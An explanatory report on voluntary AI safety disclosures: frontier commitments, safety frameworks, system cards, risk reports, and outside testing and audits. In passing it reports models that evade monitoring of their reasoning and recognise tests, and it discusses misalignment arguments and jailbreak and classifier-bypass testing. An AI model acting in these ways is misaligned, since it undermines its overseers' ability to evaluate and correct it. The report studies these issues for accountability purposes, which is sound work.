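# Voluntary safety disclosures by AI developers and outside input into them

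## What is a voluntary safety disclosure, and who outside the company can have a say in it?

A voluntary safety disclosure is safety information that an AI developer publishes even though no law requires that content in that form. "Developer" here means a company that trains and releases its own AI models. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, whose models are among the most capable. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a model as frontier if its performance is at most a year behind the best.

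AI developers hold most of the evidence about their own products. They test a model before anyone else can use it, they know what went into its training, and they may run some models only inside the company. Customers, insurers, legislators and the people their systems affect therefore depend heavily on what developers choose to disclose. Since 2023, these disclosures have settled into five main kinds of document: public commitments, safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports and incident reports.

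### From model cards to the Seoul commitments

The practice grew out of *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which suggested that anyone who releases a trained model should attach a record of one to two pages, called a model card. The card would give the model's maker and version, the uses its makers intended, the uses they advised against, and its measured performance broken down by groups such as age, sex and skin type. The breakdown was central to the proposal. Researchers had found that commercial face-recognition systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women, but only after the systems were in use, and a single average score would have hidden the difference. Mitchell and colleagues wrote for a wide readership, including people who might need the card to seek a remedy for harm. They did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques.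 Much of this arrangement survives today, with the maker writing the card about its own product and deciding what is too sensitive to include.

Governments then obtained promises of documentation from developers. In July 2023 seven American companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight commitments, published in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Two matter most for disclosure. One was to let both outsiders and their own staff attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. The other was to publish a report for every significant new public release, covering the safety tests, the model's limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The report would include findings on dangerous capabilities only to the extent that publishing them was responsible.

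Where the 2023 White House commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. The wording leaves open whether the bar rises as better models appear. If it does, a company that releases a strong model just behind the leader owes no report. On the day the commitments were announced, the Associated Press noted that some called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. PBS ran the story as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September. The White House called the commitments a bridge to government action in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*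 (2023).

The first safety frameworks appeared the same autumn. Anthropic released version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published safety policies ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes the underlying idea, which it calls "responsible capability scaling". A company assesses the risks of its models, sets danger thresholds in advance, commits to specific safeguards at each threshold, and is prepared to pause if those safeguards are not in place. The government said that companies were not required to adopt any of this.

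At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government stressed that the signatories included firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. The companies committed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the wording of the commitments, including two clauses that deal with outsiders.

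Clause VII commits each company to tell the public how it carries out the other commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company should still give the unpublished details to trusted actors, including its home government, "as appropriate". Clause VIII commits each company to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help assess the risks of its models, judge whether its framework is adequate, and check that it follows the framework. These outsiders include government bodies, researchers, civil-society groups and ordinary citizens.

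The exceptions give signatories a lot of discretion. Under clause VII, the company weighs its own commercial secrets against the benefit to society. Clause VIII requires a company only to explain outside involvement, so it could comply by announcing that nobody outside takes part. The commitments also cover risk assessment before and during training, when no product exists for the public to examine. Belfield (2025) discusses this early stage in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*

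A public commitment gives outsiders a standard to which they can later hold the company, but it contains no evidence about any model. Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets a penalty for breaking a commitment.

### What each later document can tell a reader

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, is one example. Its central table lists capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. One threshold is an AI system that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as science undergraduates, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with potential for catastrophic damage. For this threshold, the table lists the protections Anthropic plans, including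 classifiers (separate filters that screen for dangerous content), controls on who may bypass them, and security measures. Another column gives Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company writes that it cannot commit to following on its own.

An outsider can learn from such a document what the company regards as dangerous and what it says it will do about it, but not whether the safeguards work or how long the policy will last. Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions of its policy in under three years. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the 2023 policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risk acceptable. The 2026 text replaces that absolute promise with one that separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it hopes the industry will do. Anthropic's reason is that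 if it paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace. The Seoul commitments permit such changes, provided the company explains them in public.

A system card, which some companies call a model card, accompanies the release of a particular model and describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. It derives loosely from the two-page model card of 2018 but is much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, assesses the model against the thresholds in the company's framework. The company concludes that the model can help with known chemical and biological weapons but cannot yet replace the rare experts needed for novel ones. The card also reports unfavorable results. When tested without the usual production safeguards on agentic tasks, in which a model acts with some independence on a computer, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less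 often than any other model in the comparison.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol contains similar admissions. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that Astra is better than its predecessor at evading some monitoring of its written reasoning and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. He credits OpenAI for speaking plainly, but concludes that test scores mean less once a model can tell a test from real use. The problem extends well beyond OpenAI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to recognise tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

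Even a candid card doesn't give readers enough information to make an independent judgement. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, whether its conclusions generalise, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Unflattering disclosures are some evidence of honesty, but they cannot show what else the company found.

A risk report is a periodic document that assesses the overall risk of a developer's models and the safeguards around them, not just a single release. Anthropic made these reports a requirement of its framework in 2026 and promised to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is more an argument than a table of results. On misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend, the company makes eight numbered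 claims, starting with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then lists ways its argument could fail. The report also covers unreleased models, which matters because a model can do harm inside a company before any system card exists for it.

Laying out the reasoning lets outsiders challenge individual claims, so a critic can accept the first and reject the third. But outsiders cannot recalculate conclusions expressed in terms such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", and Anthropic redacts some details, for example about its training methods and the organisations it works with.

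The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* defines incident reporting as formal notice to a government body that a qualifying safety or security incident has occurred. The forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It distinguishes this notice, which is usually required by law but can be voluntary, from warnings that companies share with each other. Neither the notices nor the warnings are made public by default. The forum's members agreed in March 2025 to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

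The AI Incident Database, established by the Partnership on AI, is a public record of harms involving AI. It held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues examined it in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024). They noted that it covers only tangible harms from deployed systems, not near misses or vulnerabilities. They proposed that developers also report near misses to governments, independent experts, and other developers that contribute their own reports. Readers can learn from an incident report that a safeguard failed, and sometimes why. But they can infer little about a company's safety from a lack of reports while the company decides what counts as an incident.

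### Four things an outsider can do

Companies use phrases such as "external input" and "third-party assessment" for very different activities. To see the differences, suppose a developer states that its new model cannot meaningfully help anyone build a biological weapon.

A company might *consult* people about a claim in its disclosure. A biosecurity specialist or a ministry could advise on how much help from a model would be too much. The Seoul commitments call for such thresholds to be set with input from trusted actors. Members of the public could also say which risks they would accept. Advisers don't need access to the model, and the company may ignore their advice.

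*Testing* means working with the model itself. The outsider tries to get dangerous help from it and records the responses. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release tests by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers then fixed. How independent the test is depends on who designs it. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, distinguishes assessors who bring their own methods from specialists whom a developer engages to extend its own team. Only the first group independently checks the company's conclusions.

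The startup Gray Swan runs a public tracker of 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan pays for the public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also develops benchmarks with Nvidia, but an Nvidia model still received the worst score for resisting hidden malicious instructions. However the testing is funded or arranged, a failed attempt to extract dangerous help from a model shows only that those testers did not succeed with the time and access they had.

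A *reviewer* examines the developer's evidence and reasoning. The forum describes reviews of several depths, in which an outsider can rerun the most important tests, ask whether they measure the right thing, or follow the whole argument from results to the decision to release. In the biological case, the reviewer might ask whether questions about laboratory protocols test for the real obstacle to making a weapon or only for general knowledge of microbes. Reviewers also look for selective use of favourable data and for arguments that treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. Anthropic's framework provides for outside review of risk reports, and since April 2026 the company has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request such a review and to approve the company's choice of reviewer. The forum concedes that a review on paper is limited because documents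 describe how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they work in daily operation.

To *audit* the claim is to establish whether it is true, for example whether the company ran the tests it describes on the model it released, and whether the biological safeguards are switched on wherever customers can reach the model. Brundage and colleagues call the confirmation of a specific claim "verification" and the measurement of a system or organisation "evaluation". Their proposed audit combines the two and gives auditors deep access to non-public information, such as internal records, training processes and interviews with staff. They grade audits on four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the first, and the two highest are not yet feasible. Only at the fourth level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. Several of the authors work for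 organisations that assess AI systems and might gain from a market in audits, which is a reason to discount their enthusiasm somewhat. Their admission about current practice runs against that interest and is easier to believe. The Frontier Model Forum's account of third-party assessment leaves broader auditing outside its scope.

These distinctions help readers interpret brief mentions of outsiders in company documents. In the Opus 5.5 system card, for example, Anthropic writes that external testing was consistent with its conclusion about the model's ability to automate AI research. Readers can conclude from this that someone outside the company tested the model, but not that anyone outside reviewed the company's reasoning, let alone audited its records.

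### Voluntary by degrees

The companies that made the White House commitments intended them to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. They judged that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had started to write parts of it into law.

Once a law requires some of the same content, a document's label no longer reliably shows whether a disclosure is voluntary. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses its duties under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, in separate compliance documents. Yet it also writes that the policy may serve some regulatory requirements, and in the Opus 5.5 system card it reports risk tests under both the policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework. A single document can therefore mix what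 the company must publish with what it chooses to add. It is more useful to judge each passage by whether the company could lawfully have omitted it or made it vaguer. A statute may require a developer to have a framework but still let it decide how much to reveal about a test that went badly.

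## What do the companies publish, and how is a report put together?

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets out in unusual detail how the company's staff must prepare a risk report. Anthropic first applied that version to the report it published in August.

### The making of a risk report

Each report must describe Anthropic's models and conduct as they stood on its coverage date, which can be at most 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced this rule in July so that staff would not have to work very recent developments into a long document at short notice. The August report used the full 30 days, covering the period to 15 July and coming out on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic may mention later events but does not promise a complete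 account of them.

The report covers every model that is publicly available on the coverage date. It covers an unreleased model only if Anthropic has decided, by the time of publication, that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research could significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. Any internal model that does large-scale research fully autonomously qualifies automatically. In August the company disclosed one such internal model, Model 2, which it has no plans to release. The Next Web reports that Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, and had not gone through the full set of pre-release tests. The disclosure therefore gave readers less evidence about the model than a system card normally would.

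Anthropic promises a report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis of a single model if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, or if it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those models do. In the second case, it must publish within 30 days of reaching that conclusion, however long its staff have already been using the model, so a slow assessment would delay publication without breaking the rule.

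Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and write the draft. They have to explain how they chose which dangers to examine, present the test results and other evidence for each model, and describe the safeguards in place on the coverage date and how well they work. They then judge how much risk remains, state whether any model has crossed a capability threshold, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. They must also review the previous report and record where the company departed from the practices described there, whether its decisions to use new models internally still look reasonable, and which safety goals it missed.

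Anthropic must meet further requirements if it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and defends its decision to continue partly by arguing that other developers would impose much of that risk anyway. The company calls this reasoning marginal risk analysis. It must then compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its verdict, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

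According to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's report is 186 pages long and almost all of the material is meaningfully new. The headings outline its argument on misalignment. The third of Anthropic's eight claims is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four supporting arguments, drawn from experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the way it trained the models in question, and its tests of their alignment. Each argument on its own supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify a stronger conclusion if they are largely independent, but much less so if they share a weakness. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could undermine several of them at once, and Anthropic lists this kind of awareness among the limitations of its case.

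Once a draft exists, the company asks its staff, and usually trusted outsiders, to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Staff may revise the draft in response, and the comments go to the executives who approve it. For an earlier report on the model Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave an internal Stress-Testing Team access to the redacted passages.

In August Anthropic added an instance of Mythos 5 as a reviewer, gave it access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model wrote its review in 24 minutes, and Anthropic published it. According to The Next Web, the model found the misalignment section candid on the whole but made three criticisms. One passage was more reassuring than the full record supported. A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed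 repeatedly, so some evaluations leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also redacted an entire incident that the model ranked among the most informative about alignment. The company called these criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth covering in more detail had there been more time.

A Claude model cannot judge Claude models independently, a conflict stated at the start of the review. The review was still useful because it contained facts readers could not otherwise have known, including that senior people had disagreed over whether to raise the risk level.

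The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, give final approval. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company may proceed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report, the decision and the internal comments only afterwards, but they must approve the report themselves when marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to proceed. Nobody outside management routinely has to agree before a report goes out. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves releases and receives reports of breaches. Staff can take a complaint to someone else, including a board member if it concerns the officer.

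Anthropic then prepares the public version. It may remove text to comply with the law, protect its intellectual property, prevent misuse of dangerous information or protect people's privacy, and it says it may have other reasons. Since July it has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. Readers can still learn very little about what was removed. In the contents list of the first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic marks one entire appendix only as redacted.

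Employees provide a partial check on these cuts. At least 200 of them must receive the complete text, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. Before July, all staff with regular clearance were to receive the complete text. Anthropic says it made the change because the company has grown and some of the evidence is sensitive. It relies on employees to object if the public version omits too much for an outside researcher to meaningfully judge its conclusions. Two hundred readers are still a large group of potential objectors, but staff who see only the lightly redacted version cannot judge what is missing from it.

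Anthropic has promised that after publication it will either keep its practices in line with what it described or report the changes. The August report contains a serious correction of this kind. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and converse with models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find the affected traffic later without going back to the raw transcripts.

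Anthropic had a model search the transcripts and flag suspicious ones. Most of those came from its own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 that did not, plus a random sample of 30 from the testing exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". When it wrote the February report, it had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and analyzing the evidence it did consider more carefully would not have fixed that omission.

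### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends to everyone

The policy's table lists Anthropic's plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry at four capability thresholds. Two thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for novel ones. The other two concern misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and the automation of research. The plans and recommendations differ in ambition, and the plans are mostly things Anthropic will do, whereas the recommendations describe what a developer should be able to show.

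For the automated research threshold, Anthropic's own plans differ from its recommendations for the whole industry. It plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically and improve the attacks it uses to test its own safeguards. Under its industry-wide recommendations, a developer would have to argue convincingly that even a malicious insider with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, could not do much to enable a catastrophe. A company could do everything Anthropic plans to do and still be unable to make that argument.

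Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet its own recommendations for the industry on known weapons and misalignment. It does not state this expectation for novel weapons. For those, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon. Its industry recommendation on novel weapons is stricter than this plan and would probably require security roughly at "SL4", a level defined by the research organisation RAND, to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model.

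thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new policy a plan of action and not a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change its contents at any time. He also argues that if the recommendations describe what it would take to keep the world safe, a company that does less is by its own account not doing enough. Anthropic's worry about pausing alone may justify the gap between the columns, but it does not close it. The arrangement does at least let a reader see where the gap lies.

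Some promises now depend on competitors. Version 3.0 replaced the earlier pledge to pause with a promise to delay development in certain situations once the company has a model past the threshold for automated research. If it has a clear lead over everyone else, it will delay until it can argue that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses the lead. If there is strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them.

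A separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets dated goals that Anthropic describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. One goal, described in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to have an internal method by January 2027 that could find ways around the company's weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The programme pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic compared an automated system with bounties run between April and September 2026 and declared the goal met on 6 October. The goal was specific enough that the company could have clearly missed it, but Anthropic designed the test and judged the result itself.

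### How other developers' documents differ

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Staff write internal reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI publishes a system card with the results and the reasoning behind the release, but not the internal reports.

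OpenAI also posts some test results on its Safety Evaluations Hub, a website it opened in May 2025 and can update between releases. At launch, the hub covered harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), false statements and conflicts between instructions. Readers can use these results to compare models on everyday failures, but not to judge how close a model is to one of the framework's thresholds, so the hub cannot replace a system card.

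Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, automated research and harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. The company also publishes model cards, and in November 2025 it added a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro's results under the framework. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 is narrower, with thresholds only for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons.

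xAI chose a different kind of threshold in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. Where its competitors describe a dangerous ability in words, xAI sets some limits as scores. A model should, for example, give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. An outsider can check a score far more easily than a judgement about "significant help". But the score measures only honesty under test conditions, and a model could pass while remaining dangerous in ways the test does not touch.

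In China, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains the Intern models, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sorts risks into green, yellow and red zones. A model in the green zone can be deployed normally, one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, and one in the red zone should be suspended. The laboratory applied the framework to models from many developers in a separate technical report.

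The table compares these policies with Anthropic's. Developers revise their policies often, so each row applies only to the version named.

| Developer and document | Timing | Main risks covered | Who signs off | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, risk reports, system cards | Risk report every 3–6 months; system card with a release | Chemical and biological weapons, misalignment, automated research | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Redacted passages; a full account of events after the coverage date |
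| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework (April 2025), system cards, online results | System card with a major release; website updated periodically | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chief executive or delegate; board can reverse | Full internal reports; details the company redacts or summarises |
| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), model cards, framework reports | Mainly with model releases | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research, misalignment | A corporate governance body that the framework does not name | A fixed calendar for reports |
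| Meta: Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Assessment before release | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | A leadership group | Thresholds for loss of control over a model |
| xAI: Risk Management Framework (August 2025), model cards | Mainly with model releases | Malicious use, loss of control | "Risk owners" for each area; no single named approver | A full argument from test scores to overall risk |
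| Shanghai AI Laboratory: Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (July 2025), technical report | Not tied to a single release | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Response depends on the risk zone | A detailed account of any single model |

The timing of reports matters most for unreleased models, because documents published with a model's release don't cover them. Anthropic's periodic reports can, although the company still decides which of these models are risky enough to include.

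### Following one claim back to its evidence

In the August report, Anthropic said that its models had not crossed the threshold for automated research. If they had, the company would have to carry out the plans it attached to that threshold and get outside review of any heavily redacted report. The people who judge whether the threshold has been crossed therefore also determine whether such a review is required.

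A model can cross the threshold in two ways. The first is being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it saw sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly to the research. The second also requires a plausible case that automated research is a substantial cause and that progress will accelerate further.

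In Anthropic's example of doubling the rate of progress, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient. These gains multiply, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means achieving two years' growth, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), in one year. This differs from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the research effort need not produce twice the progress.

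Anthropic changed the wording of the threshold while applying it. Version 3.0 described compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one, which readers could take to mean either progress or productivity. In April, Anthropic settled on progress. In July, a week before the August report's coverage date, it added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall rate stayed constant or slowed. Anthropic reasons that other factors could keep offsetting the AI's contribution, so there would be no runaway acceleration. This definition is coherent, but it means a model could do a great deal of the research without crossing the threshold.

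The threshold for novel weapons changed in a similar way. Until May it covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic acknowledged in August that its models might give such attackers significant uplift, but concluded that they did not meet the new definition. Two findings that a threshold was "not crossed" are therefore directly comparable only if they use the same definition.

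The clearest evaluations behind Anthropic's verdict on automated research have saturated, meaning that models already score too highly for the tests to distinguish well between them. Anthropic also reported that Claude wrote a large majority of the code the company merged into production, and that this made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. These facts are relevant to the verdict but do not settle it, because the threshold measures the rate of progress, not the share of code or the speed of research. Model 2 scored roughly 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, with wide error bars.

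Deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold therefore depends heavily on expert judgement. Anthropic had already conceded this in February, when it ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold. The company wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, read a private version of the report along with extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it was less sure than Anthropic that the models were below the threshold, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed it. Anthropic intends the threshold as an early warning, so a model could cross it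 while the immediate danger is still low.

METR also estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models in October. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. If that share is even roughly right, the condition about the cause is easily met, and the dispute is about the rate, which could be well below or above double. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR took the same findings as a sign that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold. The October estimate cannot by itself prove the August verdict wrong, because it covers a later period and newer models.

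The estimated acceleration also depends on the baseline period. According to thezvi, METR's comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's definition requires a period without significant AI contributions to research. If AI was already helping by 2025, the baseline rate would be too high and the estimate would understate the true acceleration.

Anthropic has since written in a filing for its planned share offering that it may soon reach the threshold, though none of its current models had been found to exceed it, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. The company was also considering another update to its policy. Its definition of the threshold counts a doubling that it "observes or expects", but it has not specified how confident it must be in an expected doubling for that to count.

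A member of the public cannot resolve these questions from the published text. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that the details could help other developers accelerate. Full publication might not have ended the argument, since METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too. But the missing data can change what a reader concludes. thezvi writes that, from the scores of public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks that reading becomes untenable once the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, which the public could not test, are added.

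## Do companies publish what they promised to publish?

Companies that signed the White House and Seoul commitments mostly promised to take actions, such as testing a model or protecting it from theft, and made far fewer promises to publish information. Outsiders have only published documents to check, so a low score can mean either that a company did nothing or that it did the work but did not disclose it.

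### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point if its own documents, made public by 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 75.6 per cent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

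The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple scored lowest, at 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies that signed in the first round scored much higher than those that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories were already working in ways that fitted the commitments, in which case a high score is weak evidence that signing changed anything.

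One of the eight commitments was a promise to publish. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which also helps to sell them, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. The other eleven did not necessarily break a promise. The July 2023 text covered only models beyond the industry frontier. For the companies that joined that September, the White House changed the threshold to the signatory's own most advanced model, so even a company far behind the leaders could have to report. But some signatories hardly develop models at all.

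Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92 per cent, but half of them make no models that produce either and received the points automatically. The other half averaged 84 per cent. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The paper gives that average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which has both a score of zero and full marks in different parts of the paper. At least ten companies scored zero whichever Palantir score is used.

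Companies can partly defend their silence about security, because a detailed account could help a thief and they never promised to publish one. Wang and colleagues argue that most could probably say more, since each security indicator was satisfied by at least one company. Companies have a weaker defense for silence about rewards for outsiders who report flaws, because a reward can't attract reports if nobody knows about it. Eight companies also scored zero on this measure.

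Some companies claimed to have done better than they scored. Meta said that publishing material about its models met the commitment to share information with governments and other companies. The researchers gave no credit for this because they thought the commitment required more than public documents. Salesforce pointed to its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. Such disputes are hard to settle because the White House never specified what evidence would be enough. Anthropic keeps a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the steps it says it has taken, a practice Wang and colleagues recommend to other companies.

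### Who published a safety framework

The central Seoul promise, to publish a safety framework, is easier to check because it only requires seeing whether a framework exists. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that twelve companies had published one. Six others had promised one but not published it: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. These figures include companies that joined after the summit. Of the sixteen original signatories, ten had published a framework, four had not, and two, IBM and Samsung, appear in neither group.

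Signatories had until February 2025 to publish their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not done so. DeepSeek and Alibaba had no published frameworks either, but they had not signed.

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI also scored the content of each of the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria, grouped under identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic's framework (version 2.2, since replaced) scored 34 per cent, OpenAI's 33, Google DeepMind's 20 and Cohere's 8. The median was 18.

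Anthropic's 34 per cent is a score against criteria adapted from practices in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The companies did not promise in Seoul to match those practices, so the score does not mean that Anthropic kept a third of its promise. A fairer comparison is with the 54 per cent that a company would score by copying the best existing passage on each criterion, since at least one competitor has already written each of those passages. The companies did promise in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but all twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

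A company can also keep a framework online but change its contents. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared twelve pairs of successive versions from seven developers and checked whether a reader could learn of each significant change to a commitment from the company's public account of the revision alone.

For eight of the pairs, the company had published an account of the changes. These eight revisions contained 392 significant changes, and the accounts left out 118 of them (30 per cent). For another 134, the company gave the general subject without saying what had changed or in which direction. xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions.

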